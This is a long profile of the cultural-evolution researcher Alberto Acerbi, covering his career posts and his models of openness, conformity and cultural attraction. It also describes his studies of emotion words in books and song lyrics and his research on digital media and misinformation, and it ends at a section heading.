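# Alberto Acerbi: career and research in cultural evolution, digital media and AI

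## Acerbi's training, academic posts and field of research

Alberto Acerbi is an Italian researcher in cultural evolution, the study of how ideas, stories, skills and habits spread, persist and change in populations. He works in the sociology department of the University of Trento, where he became an associate professor in 2025 after three years as an assistant professor. His homepage places his work between psychology, anthropology and sociology. His main methods are individual-based models, which are computer simulations of many individuals who follow simple rules, and quantitative analysis of large collections of cultural data.

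Acerbi's career has taken him to five countries and to departments of anthropology, innovation science, psychology and sociology. He has asked much the same question throughout, why some things catch on and last, while his material has changed from simulated robots to digitised books, then to social media and, since 2023, to the output of AI systems.

### The field and its terms

Mesoudi (2021) notes in *Simulation Models of Cultural Evolution in R* that scientists mostly apply the theory of evolution to genetic change. Culture also varies and people also inherit it, but they can learn it from anybody, whereas they inherit genes only from their two parents.

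This kind of learning is called cultural transmission, the passing of information from one person to another by teaching, copying, retelling or sharing. Someone takes part in it when they learn to make lasagne from an aunt, and again when they later switch to a recipe from a website. In *Model 6*, Mesoudi says the possible sources include parents, other relatives, teachers, peers, and strangers whom the learner meets only in books or on the internet.

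A content bias is a tendency to notice, remember or pass on some kinds of content more than others. The word "bias" implies no fault. For example, news that a dog on the next street bites will probably reach more neighbours than news that it is friendly. The kinds of content Acerbi discusses most often are threats, disgust, negative emotion and gossip. People may also copy someone because of that person's prestige, which researchers call prestige bias. A teenager might copy a footballer's haircut, for instance, largely regardless of how it looks. Acerbi came to doubt that prestige bias explains very much, and wrote in *A précis of 'Cultural Evolution in the Digital Age'* (Cognition and Culture, 2020) that the influence of prestigious people is real but limited, and depends on many other factors.

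Cultural attraction is the tendency of people to change what they receive in similar directions, so that some forms become common without faithful copying. For example, each relative who retells a family story drops the dull parts and fills the gaps with whatever makes it coherent or funny. Since the relatives tend to drop and add much the same things, after twenty years the family has one polished version that nobody copied word for word. The idea comes from the Paris School of cultural evolution, and Acerbi (2025), in *Cultural evolution and cultural attraction*, names it as the inspiration for much of his research. On this view, people continually rebuild culture in their own heads and conversations rather than mostly copying it.

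A taste for frightening stories can produce both content bias, where people favour one story over another, and attraction, where they alter the story they have. The more traditional "selectionist" models explain cultural change by people choosing among variants and copying the ones they choose, which leaves less room for systematic alteration. Acerbi has tried to narrow the gap between the two camps, including in a 2015 paper with Alex Mesoudi, *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?* He does not think that attraction explains everything. In the Cognition and Culture précis, he rates his chance of arriving unaided at quantum mechanics, or even at a decent recipe for lasagne, as "infinitely low". Such knowledge survives only if people transmit it accurately.

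Researchers often observe these changes with a transmission chain, an experiment that resembles the telephone game. Typically, the first participant reads a short story and writes it down from memory, the second reads that version and does the same, and so on. Researchers keep every version, so they can see at which step a detail disappeared and, with enough chains, which kinds of detail tend to survive.

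### Siena, Rome and Leipzig, 2002–2008

According to his CV (Acerbi, 2025), Acerbi has an MA in philosophy (2002) and a PhD in anthropology (2007), both from the University of Siena. From 2004 to 2007, the last years of his doctorate, he was also a research assistant at the Institute of Cognitive Sciences and Technologies in Rome, part of Italy's National Research Council (CNR).

In *Individual-based models of cultural evolution*, Acerbi recalls starting out "as an artificial life/robotics researcher". Artificial life researchers try to understand living behaviour by building simulated or robotic creatures that show it. In 2005 he also published, in Italian, a review of cognitive anthropology, the branch of anthropology concerned with how the mind shapes culture, and an essay on whether a "folkanthropology" exists. So the interest in psychology that later drew him to cultural attraction was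 there from the beginning of his career.

In Rome Acerbi worked mainly with Domenico Parisi, Stefano Nolfi and Davide Marocco. In *Cultural Transmission Between and Within Generations*, Acerbi and Parisi (2006) simulated creatures that learn from their elders or their peers which mushrooms to eat, and found that some learning from peers helps when the environment suddenly changes. In *Social learning and cultural evolution in embodied and situated agents*, Acerbi and Nolfi gave simulated foragers an experienced individual to imitate, and found that the foragers did best when they also practised on their own. In *Social Facilitation on the Development of Foraging Behaviors*, Acerbi, Marocco and Nolfi (2007) had ten mobile robots develop a simple foraging behaviour, with the number of robots nearby determining how strongly each one learned from its own experience. Parisi seems to have remained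 an influence on Acerbi, who years later spoke at an event about him at La Sapienza university in Rome (*Simulare la cultura*, "Simulating culture").

Acerbi then spent a postdoctoral year at the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology in Leipzig (2007–2008). In work from this period unrelated to culture, Acerbi and Charles Nunn simulated the evolution of sleep to look for ecological reasons why species differ in how long they sleep and in how many bouts. The two published on sleep in 2008 and 2011. Acerbi also continued to work on robots. *Social Learning in Embodied Agents*, by Acerbi, Marocco and Vogt, introduced a special double issue of the journal *Connection Science* on machines and simulated creatures that learn from one another.

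### Stockholm and Bologna, 2008–2012

Acerbi's CV lists his next post as a single entry with two institutions, Stockholm University's Centre for the Study of Cultural Evolution and the University of Bologna. A grant of about €30,000 from the Wenner-Gren foundation covered 2010 to 2012. During this post, culture became his main subject, and Magnus Enquist and Stefano Ghirlanda became his main co-authors.

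Much of what the three wrote together is about how the things people learn can change how they learn afterwards, which simple models of copying leave out. A child whose parents teach her to distrust strangers, for example, will learn less from strangers from then on. Acerbi and his co-authors call learned traits that have this effect "regulatory traits". In a 2009 article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, they used this idea to model how openness and conservatism develop. In 2012 they used a related idea, that people copy tastes as well as the objects of taste, to produce fashion cycles in a simulation. In these years Acerbi also began to publish with Claudio Tennie on the difference between copying what someone does and copying only the result, a collaboration that continued for more than a decade.

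### Bristol, Eindhoven and the turn to digital media, 2013–2019

In 2013 Acerbi went to the Department of Archaeology and Anthropology at the University of Bristol on a Newton International Fellowship worth about £187,000. According to the university's *Newton International Fellowships* entry, the fellowship was titled "Cultural evolution online: new models for a new era" and ran from 1 January 2013 to 1 January 2015.

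Most of Acerbi's work from his Bristol years was not about life online. With Alex Bentley and Vasileios Lampos, he counted emotion words in digitised twentieth-century books. With Ghirlanda and Harold Herzog, he studied the popularity of dog breeds, including the effect of dogs in films. Both projects examined offline culture that had left large records.

Acerbi's turn to digital media is hard to date exactly. The word "online" was in the project's title from the start, but in *Digital media and cultural evolution*, Acerbi (2026) dates his interest in the subject from 2015, and in the Cognition and Culture précis he says he first thought of a book on it in early 2016. The later dates fit his publications better, since the first article on his CV with digital media in its title came out in 2016. He probably used the web mainly as a new source of data at first, and began to study it as a subject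 in its own right only after the fellowship ended. In the précis, he says he chose the topic because he wanted to apply the theory to something of practical importance, and because he thought at least some studies of online behaviour combined sophisticated computing with rather crude ideas of how people think and interact.

From 2015 to 2019, Acerbi was a researcher at the School of Innovation Science at Eindhoven University of Technology, in the Netherlands. He continued his earlier research there alongside his newer work on digital media. He studied emotion and death in fiction with Olivier Morin, and folktales and famous quotations with Jamie Tehrani. With Tennie and Mesoudi, he ran an experiment on when people gain by learning from others. His digital media research led to a 2019 article on online misinformation and to the book *Cultural Evolution in the Digital Age*, published by Oxford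 University Press.

### Brunel and Trento, from 2019

From 2019 to 2023, Acerbi was a lecturer at the Centre for Culture and Evolution in Brunel University London's Division of Psychology. He taught statistics and the psychology of social media there, and wrote a manual of individual-based modelling with Mesoudi and Marco Smolla. In 2020, an award of about £9,000 funded his research on whether the medium changes which content succeeds, specifically whether people share the same stories on Facebook that they retell.

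During this period, Acerbi first published with several people who collaborated on his better-known recent work. He wrote with Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier on whether to fight misinformation or promote reliable information, and Altay also co-wrote later papers with him about misinformation and the fear of it. Joseph Stubbersfield worked with him on voter-fraud rumours on Twitter and on the 2023 experiments that used transmission chains to test large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

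The Brunel and Trento posts overlap on Acerbi's CV, with Brunel running to 2023 and Trento beginning in 2022. In August 2022 the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Cultural evolution in the digital age* (2022) still described him as a Brunel lecturer, for a talk in Berlin. The teaching he lists at Brunel ends in 2023, the same year his listed teaching at Trento starts, so he may have held both posts for a time, or taken up the Trento one in stages.

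At Trento he teaches a master's course in cultural analytics and co-teaches another on digital media and politics. Since moving there, he has worked with Italian colleagues Eliana Fattorini, Massimiano Bucchi and Enzo Loner on a study of how the European Commission talks about disinformation. Outside the university, he runs a free newsletter in Italian, *Cinque link a settimana* ("Five links a week"), on cultural evolution and digital technology.

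Two grants have shaped Acerbi's work at Trento. The first, about €186,000 from the John Templeton Foundation in 2022, funded research on true news and paid for a postdoctoral researcher, Kyle Fischer, from 2023 to 2025. According to the foundation's *Changing the perspective on social media interventions*, misinformation makes up a small share of what people see on social media, and people mostly engage with the misinformation that suits what they already believe. If both points hold, slightly increasing the credibility and spread of reliable news should do more good than attacking falsehoods directly, because there is so much more reliable news. The project therefore set out to test whether true stories draw more engagement when they contain positive or negative emotion, threats, or disparagement of other groups. The plan does not address whether a news outlet that won readers by disparaging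 other groups would leave the public better informed.

The second grant, £295,318.77 from the Leverhulme Trust, supports "Weaponised Pasts", a project on hostility that people justify by appeal to the past. It runs from April 2025 to March 2028, according to the University of Edinburgh's project record. Chiara Bonacchi, who works on heritage and text mining at Edinburgh, leads the project, and Acerbi and the psychologist Zachary Horne are co-investigators. The team's example is Cheddar Man, who died in England about 10,000 years ago. In 2018 researchers reported from his DNA that he had dark to black skin and blue eyes. Several outlets called him "the first Brit", and people online used the news to support racist and antisemitic views. Similar posts reappeared during the 2024 British riots.

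One part of the project examines British newspaper articles and tweets about archaeological discoveries to find which themes and wordings go with hostility. The other tests those features in experiments, including transmission chains, which Bonacchi describes in the University of Edinburgh's *Dr Chiara Bonacchi awarded a Leverhulme Research Project Grant* as a "controlled laboratory version" of the telephone game. The experiments are useful because, by varying the wording, they can test whether wording that occurs with hostility in tweets also causes it. According to the University of Edinburgh project page, Acerbi's task is to develop the project's cultural evolution framework. John-Paul Martindale has worked on the project as a postdoctoral researcher since 2025 and Emily Line since 2026.

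## Computer models and historical data on how culture changes

Acerbi uses computer models to work out how culture would change in a population whose members learned from one another by a given rule. He also studies how culture has changed in the past, using archives that are mostly of books and songs.

### How an individual-based model runs

To run an individual-based model, the researcher creates, say, a hundred simulated individuals and gives each a few numbers that represent what they know or like. The program then repeats a short cycle. Each individual observes another and may copy what they see, according to a rule that involves chance. A few individuals die, and newcomers who know nothing replace them. The cycle ends with a measurement of the whole population, such as the share who have a certain habit. Because chance makes every run different, the researcher repeats the simulation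 many times and averages the results, then changes one setting and repeats the process.

In 2022 Acerbi, Mesoudi and Smolla published a step-by-step book on writing computer models of cultural change in R, a free programming language for statistics. Acerbi's CV links to a free online version.

### Openness and conservatism

In *Cultural evolution developing its own rules*, Ghirlanda, Enquist and Nakamaru (2006) modelled populations in which learning could change people's willingness to learn from others. The simulated populations quickly became conservative, because an open person may lose their openness at the next encounter, while nobody can persuade a person who has learned to ignore others to become open again.

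Real people do not reject everything new, so in *Cultural evolution and individual development of openness and conservatism*, Acerbi, Enquist and Ghirlanda (2009) looked for a way openness could survive. They proposed that people have to learn something before others want to learn from them. A person who becomes closed-minded at fifteen may never acquire the skills that would lead others to copy them, so their closed-mindedness may not spread.

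This is not enough when there is very little to learn. In the simplest version of the model, people are either open or conservative, and either effective or ineffective at passing on their traits. With a hundred encounters in a lifetime and a 50% chance that copying succeeds, 46% of the population ends up conservative and effective, and only 4% open and effective. People who become effective while still open soon copy conservatism from someone and stay conservative until they die.

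In the fuller version, each individual has between one and fifty pairs of features and preferences. A feature might be a way of dressing or of playing music, and the matching preference is how much the individual likes it in others. Both range from 0 to 1. To calculate the probability that one person copies another, the program multiplies each of the observer's preferences by the other person's matching feature and averages the products. For example, an observer with preferences of 1 and 0.5 who meets someone with features of 0.8 and 0.4 has a 50% chance of copying them. The observer may then take on any of that person's features and preferences, including ones with little appeal, much as fans copy a pop star's clothes because they like the music. Newcomers start with every preference at 1 and every feature at 0, so they like every feature in others but display none themselves.

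Acerbi and his co-authors ran this model with 100 individuals for 10,000 steps. With ten pairs, the population stayed open when each trait had a 25% chance of being copied in a successful encounter, but turned conservative when the chance was 50%. At 50%, newcomers picked up both an older person's skills and their conservatism within a few encounters. At 5%, there was little copying because hardly anyone acquired anything worth copying. With fifty pairs, the population stayed open even when copying was extremely easy, because newcomers still needed much of their lives to become worth copying.

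Older individuals in the simulation were less open than younger ones and changed more slowly. Acerbi and colleagues point out that personality surveys have found the same, with larger changes between the ages of 30 and 50 than between 50 and 70. The match is encouraging but weak evidence, because the model leaves out genes, friendships and the usefulness of what people learn, and could match the surveys for the wrong reasons. The researchers knew of no data that directly tested their more distinctive prediction, that people stay open longer where there is more to learn.

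In 2010, *Current Anthropology* published an exchange about the 2006 model. Julian Xue and Andre Costopoulos had built a variant in which people did not become highly persuasive and different cultural traits could coexist. Acerbi helped produce new simulations for the reply and joined the original three researchers as a co-author. In *The Sometimes Evitable Route to Conservatism and Persuasiveness*, Ghirlanda, Acerbi and colleagues (2010) accepted that even the 2006 model did not always produce persuasive people, and worked out why. If a person has openness p and persuasiveness q, and the population averages are P and Q, the person keeps their traits for about 1/(pQ) encounters, and others copy them about Pq/(pQ) times in that period. When p and q are both 0.5, raising persuasiveness to its maximum of 1 doubles the number of copies, but lowering openness to 0.05 multiplies it by ten. Openness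 therefore falls much faster than persuasiveness rises.

Ghirlanda and colleagues were less impressed by the surviving diversity, because it depended on a rule that gave people a new, random level of openness whenever they adopted a new trait. People who copy tend to be open, so the new level was usually lower, and the population became so closed that hardly anything changed. The researchers thought such a rule suited religious conversion better than adopting someone's taste in food.

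### Copying or attraction

In all these models, people copy traits more or less intact. The main theoretical dispute in Acerbi's field is whether people do this in real life and whether traditions depend on it. Acerbi and Mesoudi (2015), in *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?*, contrast baby names with Cinderella. Parents choose a name from those already in use and pass it on unchanged, so some names become more common and others less. Nobody retells Cinderella word for word, but the pumpkin coach and the wicked stepmother keep returning, perhaps because they are easy to remember. Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber (2014) favour attraction in *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?*, but they grant that models of selection have brought substantial progress.

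Both sides had tried to settle the matter with models. Joseph Henrich and Robert Boyd modelled people whose ideas about the moon drift towards one of two coherent views (attractors), that it is a being with intentions or that it is a big rock. In their model, if people are even slightly more likely to learn from those who think it is a rock, everyone ends up thinking so, however natural the other view is. Nicolas Claidière and Dan Sperber objected that this works because selection happens to favour one of the two attractors. If people preferred to learn from those who held some mixture of the two views, the population would still drift to one of the attractors, and selection would only determine which.

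Acerbi and Mesoudi found this reply more convincing, but concluded that models alone could not decide the question, since either side could choose assumptions that suited it. In their view, the balance differs from one subject to another. One wrong movement out of ten spoils a Windsor knot, so knots have to be copied exactly. The balance also depends on the level of detail. Retellings of Cinderella keep the plot almost intact but change the sentences. Attraction may explain why the undead in general make good characters, but selection is needed to explain why Dracula became more famous than the rest.

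Morin (2016), in *Reasons to be fussy about cultural evolution*, replied that Acerbi and Mesoudi had reconciled the two approaches too easily. They had equated attraction with "guided variation", an older idea in which people first improve a trait by themselves and others then copy the result. Morin argues that people do not separate copying from improving. Medieval scribes who corrected apparent mistakes sometimes restored the original text and sometimes corrupted it, using the same reasoning. He also compares culture to a photocopier that makes every copy slightly too dark. After enough copies of copies, the page is black, and the machine then seems to work perfectly. Buskell (2017), in *What are cultural attractors?*, likewise thinks that most researchers now accept both processes, but that merging the two approaches would be wrong.

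A hypothetical example shows how a tradition can last without faithful copying. Suppose a story exists in two forms, A and B. At each retelling, A turns into B with probability a = 0.10, and B turns into A with probability b = 0.02. If every story starts as A, then 10% are B after one retelling, about 60% after ten and about 77% after twenty. The share of B settles at a/(a + b), or about 83%, because at that point as many stories change from A to B as from B to A. It settles there even if every story starts as B. People retell both forms equally often, so selection plays no part. The shares of A and B in the population stay stable even though each line of retellings keeps switching between the two forms. If people copied ten times more accurately, with a = 0.01 and b = 0.002, the share of B would still settle at 83%, but about ten times more slowly.

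Acerbi, Charbonneau and colleagues (2021) made the same point with a simulation in *Culture without copying or selection*. They placed 100 items at random on a square, where each position stands for a combination of two features, such as an arrowhead's length and width. At each step, 100 new items replace the old ones, each based on an old item picked at random. Under what they call convergent transformation, a new item usually lands nearer the centre than the one it was based on, and items far from the centre move furthest. Their real-life example is English words in Hawaiian, where speakers turn b and f into p to fit the sounds of their language.

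The items gathered at the centre and stayed there. When the researchers replaced this pull with random copying errors, the population wandered, even when the errors were tiny. It settled only if they also added selection, by picking two old items each time and copying the one nearer the centre. The effect of the pull is unsurprising, but the simulation makes it hard to defend the inference, made by many researchers, that lasting traditions are a sign of faithful copying.

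The simulation also suggests how to tell the two processes apart in real data. Under selection, new items resembled their sources about equally closely all the way to the centre, and larger populations reached it faster. Under convergent transformation, items changed a great deal at first and very little later, and population size made no difference. Acerbi and colleagues note that invented languages in experiments also change a lot early on and only slightly once they have acquired structure. Both signs are useful only while a tradition is still changing, because a settled tradition looks much the same under either process.

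### Weak preferences and social influence

In *Weak individual preferences stabilize culture*, Acerbi and de Courson (2025) asked a related question: whether a culture ends up where it does because people follow majorities and admired individuals, or because they have steady likes and dislikes of their own. They used mathematics and simulations, some of them adapted from the 2022 guide, and no data. In their models, majorities and admired people can favour anything, while individual preference always pushes in the same direction. They combined this preference with conformity and with the copying of particular people, testing each combination on either-or traits and on traits that vary by degree, for four cases in all.

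The preferred trait won in three of them, however weak the preference was. When people copied admired individuals, stronger admiration made the preferred trait win sooner. If everyone copies the same few people, the popularity of a trait swings more widely by chance. If a swing takes the preferred trait to 100%, it stays there because nobody has a reason to leave it, whereas after a swing to 0% the preference soon leads a few people to adopt it again.

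The exception is conformity over an either-or choice. Let p be the share of people with the preferred trait, and a the probability that someone switches to it at each step regardless of what others do. When everyone copies the majority among three randomly chosen people, the share at the next step is

p + p(1 − p)(2p − 1) + a(1 − p).

Apart from p = 1, the share stops changing only where 2p² − p + a = 0. This equation has no solution if a is above 1/8, so the preferred trait then always takes over. If a is lower, a rare trait can stay rare. With a = 0.05, for example, the trait takes over if it starts above about 44%, but otherwise settles at about 6%. If a preference slowly grew stronger, the trait's share would change little until a passed 1/8, and the trait would then spread suddenly. Acerbi and de Courson offer this as a possible explanation of cultural tipping points.

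A probability of 1/8 per step is not obviously weak, and the threshold is higher if people look at more than three others, so the article's title fits the other three cases better. In one of those cases, "conformity" means moving towards the average of three people, which narrows differences but does not pull anyone towards a majority. The researchers say that other versions need study. The model also assumes that anyone can switch to the preferred trait without help. This is reasonable for choosing pizza over boiled spinach, one of their examples, but not for a skill that takes years to learn.

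The blog post *Endogenizing Cultural Preferences* (2025) describes the article as adding "a dose of exogeneity" to an older model by Boyd and Peter Richerson, meaning that the preference comes from outside the model and nothing in the model can change it. In Acerbi's own 2009 model, people learned their preferences from one another. The 2025 result applies to tastes that culture does not easily change, and researchers have to establish case by case which tastes those are. For such tastes, a slight but steady inborn disposition towards a custom would be enough for most societies to share it.

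### Emotion words in books

A model can show that a mechanism is enough to produce a pattern, but not that it produced any particular pattern in history. Archives can show that something changed, usually without revealing which of several possible causes was responsible.

Acerbi, Lampos and colleagues (2013), in *The Expression of Emotions in 20th Century Books*, used Google's word counts from 5,195,769 scanned books, roughly 4% of all books published. They tracked how often words for anger (146 words), disgust (30), fear (92), joy (224), sadness (115) and surprise (41) appeared from 1900 to 2000. Because the number of books varies by year, they divided each count by the number of times "the" appeared that year.

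Joy words were most common relative to sadness words in the 1920s and the 1960s, and sadness words peaked around the Second World War. There was no clear change around the First World War, which is a reason not to attribute too much of the pattern to historical events. Emotion words as a whole became rarer over the century, although fear words became more common again from the 1970s. American books became more emotional than British ones, but only after about 1960. American and British use of words such as "and" and "the", which reflect style more than subject, diverged in a similar way over the same years, while use of random words and the names of large cities did not.

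Google does not disclose which books are in this collection. Other researchers had found that it contained more and more technical and scientific literature as the century went on (Morin and Acerbi, 2016, *Birth of the cool*). Chemistry textbooks contain few words for joy, so emotion words could become rarer overall even if novelists used them as often as ever. The 2013 study had found a similar decline in Google's fiction collection, but Morin and Acerbi wanted a better test. They used a newer version of that collection, with 307,527 volumes, and added two small collections for which they knew every title and author. One had 200 volumes by 22 bestselling British authors, published between 1696 and 1923. The other had 437 books from the free online library Project Gutenberg, by authors whose names began with L or R, from 1725 to 1943.

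Emotion words declined in all three collections. In the two small collections, they averaged 4.5% and 3.9% of all words, and their share fell by about 0.7 percentage points per century. The authors' age and sex, the length of the books and the size of their vocabulary did not explain the decline. Almost all of it was in positive words. The small collections make it much less likely that the trend comes from Google's choice of books, but they contain little from after the 1920s, so the evidence for most of the twentieth century still comes from Google's collection.

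The result was hard to reconcile with the theory. In experiments, people remember emotional stories better and pass them on more often, so a content bias should have made books more emotional over time. Morin and Acerbi suggest, as one possibility, that writers were returning to normal after the exuberance of the Romantics.

### Emotion in song lyrics

Pop songs allowed a more direct test of causes, because the charts record which songs and artists succeeded. *Cultural evolution of emotional expression in 50 years of song lyrics* (Brand, Acerbi and Mesoudi, 2019) analysed 4,913 songs from the annual Billboard Hot 100 between 1965 and 2015, and 159,015 songs from a lyrics website, up to 2010. In both collections, positive words became rarer and negative words more common. Use of "love" more than halved. In each year's hundred Billboard songs, "hate" appeared four or five times before 1990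 and about 24 times by the end of the period.

The researchers tested whether songwriters copied the top ten songs of the previous three years, whether they copied artists with more than ten chart entries, and whether negative songs charted higher, which would suggest that listeners preferred them. All three seemed to have small effects, mostly in the Billboard songs. After they posted a first version of the article, someone suggested that they also account for unbiased copying, in which songwriters imitate recent songs regardless of success. When they did, the effects of successful songs and artists largely disappeared. Brand and colleagues concluded that the increase in negative lyrics may be due partly to listeners' preferences and partly to unbiased copying.

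The second half of that conclusion does little to explain why lyrics became gloomier. If songwriters imitate whatever is around, this year's songs will resemble last year's, but lyrics would become gloomier only by chance. The trend looks solid, though. *Evolution of moral expression in song lyrics* (Preniqi, Kaltenbrunner and colleagues, 2026) also reports a rise in negative sentiment, anger and disgust, based on language models instead of word lists, in Billboard songs up to 2023 and in a separate collection.

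## Studies of digital media and misinformation

In *Cultural Evolution in the Digital Age* (2019), Acerbi applies the theory of cultural evolution to life online. He argues that digital media have changed how information travels far more than they have changed the people who receive it.

### Wary learners

A person who retells a story has to pay attention to it, understand it, remember it and put it into words, whereas a person who shares a post only has to want to. Sharing also copies the post exactly, so there is less of the gradual reshaping that stories undergo in a transmission chain. What people find interesting and whom they trust have changed much less than how they pass things on. Acerbi lists academic reviews on his website, including one by Joshua Conrad Jackson titled "New Technology, Same Culture".

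Acerbi describes people as "generally wary learners". Other people can be mistaken or dishonest, so learning from them would not have benefited anyone who believed everything they heard. Altay and Acerbi (2023) point out in *People believe misinformation is a threat because they assume others are gullible* that even young children reject information from incompetent or malevolent sources. Wary people can still fall for falsehoods, especially about danger. Ignoring a true warning can do much more harm than heeding a false one, so it may make sense to listen to alarming rumours that are probably untrue.

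Cognition and Culture's *Cultural evolution*, a comment from an online book club, praises the book warmly but points out that models in the field explain what spreads by what consumers want, and do little to explain why people produce it. Wikipedia's contributors, for instance, work unpaid and often anonymously. The commentator speculates that people gain from being seen as good sources. Someone who warns of a danger may earn that reputation even with a false alarm, because those who take precautions never find out whether the threat was real.

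The commentator did not count the gap as a flaw in the book, since so little was known about the subject. Acerbi has since made the subject central to his work. He now thinks that a post succeeds partly because it serves the person who posts it, for example by improving their reputation or showing which group they belong to. He also thinks that success depends on the platform and the community. He is testing this view, and reports that the kinds of content associated with high engagement differ between online communities.

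### Retelling and sharing

If people can share a story without remembering it, the stories they share may differ from the ones that survive retelling. Acerbi (2022), in *From Storytelling to Facebook*, tested this with three short stories, one each for the content biases towards negative content, threats and disgust. Each story had an attractive version, with the content expected to help it spread, and a neutral version that differed in a single detail. In the attractive version of a story about a disease outbreak in a hospital, for example, the cause was contact with faeces in the toilets, while in the neutral version the disease could spread by touch.

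In the first experiment, 1,080 people in the UK retold the stories in chains of three. There were 120 chains for each bias, half of them starting from the attractive version. Acerbi checked which of the nine to eleven pieces of information in each story survived, and a second coder also checked half of the chains. People passed on more of the story when it was negative (a coefficient of 0.126, where zero means no difference) or contained a threat (0.098). Disgust made no clear difference.

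In the second experiment, 1,200 other people read the same stories and said whether they would share them. Half imagined posting anonymously on a large network such as Reddit, and half imagined sharing with friends. The negative version roughly doubled the odds of sharing in both cases. The threat had no clear effect, and disgust made people slightly less willing to share anonymously. Overall, people agreed to share only 27% of the time anonymously and 18% of the time with friends.

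Acerbi suggests that content biases may be weaker in online sharing than in retelling. This would help to explain why false news, which often has content that people find attractive, does not spread more widely. The evidence is thin, however. When he counted only the detail that differed between a story's two versions, negative content kept its advantage, but disgust now helped a story survive retelling and threats did not. Either way, two of the three biases affected retelling and only one affected sharing, but which two affected retelling depends on the method. He also used only one story for each bias, so a result may reflect that particular story. The negative story may have done best because it differed more from its neutral version than the other two did from theirs.

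A study of real sharing by Youngblood, Stubbersfield and colleagues, including Acerbi, also found an advantage for negative content. *Negativity bias in the spread of voter fraud conspiracy theory tweets* (2023) analysed almost 4 million tweets from a community of 341,676 users who promoted claims of fraud in the 2020 US presidential election. The researchers built an individual-based model of Twitter and ran it 500,000 times with different settings to find which produced a realistic distribution of retweets. The best match had a strong content bias, with users about 24 times as likely to retweet a tweet whose attractiveness was one standard deviation above the average.

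In the model, though, attractiveness is a number that the program assigns at random. The researchers used a separate statistical analysis to find out what made real tweets attractive, and negativity had only a small effect. A tweet that was more negative by one standard deviation got about 4% more retweets according to the table of results, or 5.7% according to the text. A tweet with an image or video got about 50% more. Negativity therefore seems to account for only a small part of the strong bias in the model. The study also had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether conspiracy theories spread differently from other political tweets.

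### How much misinformation there is and what it does

Misinformation is false or misleading information, whether or not anyone intends to deceive. In *Misinformation on Misinformation* (2023), Altay, Manon Berriche and Acerbi argue that journalists and researchers overestimate both how common it is and how much it changes what people think and do.

Altay, Berriche and Acerbi argue that large engagement figures for misinformation can mislead when there is nothing to compare them with. In the roughly three months before the 2016 US election, the twenty most successful fake stories on Facebook drew nearly nine million shares, reactions and comments. If each of Facebook's 1.5 billion users at the time had shared, reacted or commented just once a week, those nine million would have been only 0.042% of the total. The three researchers also reject the popular claim that falsehoods spread faster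 than the truth, because the study behind it covered only stories that fact-checkers had examined and so left out the large volume of undisputed news, such as reports of a royal wedding.

Sharing a story also does not show that someone believes it, since people sometimes share things to mock them or to express outrage. Surveys can overstate how many people are misinformed. In one comparison, 25% of people gave a wrong answer when the survey encouraged guessing, 16% when it did not, and only 5% were both wrong and confident. In another survey, 4% of Americans reported drinking or gargling diluted bleach to protect themselves from COVID-19. When other researchers repeated the survey, such answers came from careless or joking respondents, some of whom also reported having recently had a fatal heart attack.

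Even when people believe a falsehood, it may not change their behaviour. One study followed the same people before and after the rumour that Barack Obama was a Muslim. It found that belief in the rumour grew, but almost entirely among those already inclined to dislike him, and that this belief had no measurable effect on whether people intended to vote for him.

Acerbi, Altay and Mercier (2022), in *Fighting misinformation or fighting for information?*, used a simulation of 1,000 people to put numbers on the argument behind Acerbi's Templeton project, that supporting reliable news does more good than attacking falsehoods. The studies they reviewed put misinformation at between 0.7% and 6% of Americans' online news, and at about 5% in France and 1% in Germany. They therefore assumed that 5% of news was misinformation and, on the basis of experiments, that people accepted 60% of reliable news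 and 30% of misinformation. They scored the result by subtracting the accepted misinformation from the accepted reliable news. If m is the share of misinformation, r the acceptance of reliable news and f the acceptance of misinformation, the score is on average

100 × [(1 − m)r − mf].

With their figures, the score is 55.5. It would rise to 57 if people accepted no misinformation, and to 57.4 if they instead accepted 62% of reliable news. Acerbi, Altay and Mercier report that raising acceptance of reliable news by one percentage point, to 61%, is enough to match the elimination of belief in misinformation, but by the formula it takes about 1.6 points, which is still very little. Even if people accepted 90% of misinformation, an increase of about five points would be enough.

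The conclusion held in two extended versions of the model, one in which accepting misinformation also made people reject reliable news, and one in which it made misinformation more common. In the second, misinformation came to dominate only if accepting it increased its supply about a hundred times as strongly as accepting reliable news increased the supply of reliable news.

The result depends heavily on the 5% figure for misinformation. If a broader definition put misinformation at 25%, for example, trust in reliable news would have to rise by ten points to have the same effect as eliminating misinformation. The model also leaves out how hard each change would be to achieve. Acerbi and his co-authors mention some promising ways to increase trust, such as boxes that explain who reported a story and how, but labels that rate the reliability of news sources have often had no effect. They do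 not propose abandoning efforts against misinformation, since those efforts may be part of the reason it is rare.

### The case for taking misinformation more seriously

The simulation gives every news item equal weight, so a false claim about a cancer cure counts the same as a false football rumour. Acerbi, Altay and Mercier acknowledge this but argue that a true report could counter each harmful falsehood, and that accepting the report would then do as much good as accepting the falsehood does harm. Their argument holds only if the report reaches the same people in time.

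Researchers who consider misinformation a serious threat tend to start from the harm it can do. In *A focus shift in the evaluation of misinformation interventions*, Tay, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2023) write that recent events have shown that misinformation can seriously harm individuals and societies, including through people's health behaviour. If a few falsehoods cause most of the harm, misinformation's share of all news is a poor measure of the danger.

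An article that Acerbi co-wrote with Youngblood and other colleagues explains why claims of voter fraud in the 2020 US presidential election matter. It cites polls in which up to a third of Americans believed that Joe Biden had won through fraud. Politicians used the claims to justify election audits and tighter voting laws. The claims also reduced confidence in democratic institutions among people exposed to them, and may have helped to motivate the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021.

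This can happen even if most people are not gullible and misinformation is a small share of what they read. Donald Trump, then president, promoted the claims himself, and his supporters had their own reasons to welcome them. Altay and Acerbi accept that powerful politicians play a central part in spreading misinformation in many countries, and that fears about it therefore have some basis. The low averages are a strong argument against the idea that falsehoods overwhelm the public, but they give little reason to dismiss worries about particular falsehoods that powerful people promote.

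Some of the disagreement is about how to define misinformation. According to an article published by the Pulitzer Center, one study found that fabricated news made up only 0.15% of Americans' daily media diet. Jon Roozenbeek of King's College London told a reporter that people don't see much misinformation in this narrow sense, but broader definitions also cover other false information. In a 2023 survey, 150 experts often disagreed about what counts as misinformation. Mercier and the Cambridge psychologist Sander van der Linden took different sides of the dispute in Undark's podcast *Is the Misinformation Crisis Overblown?* (2024).

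### Why people fear misinformation

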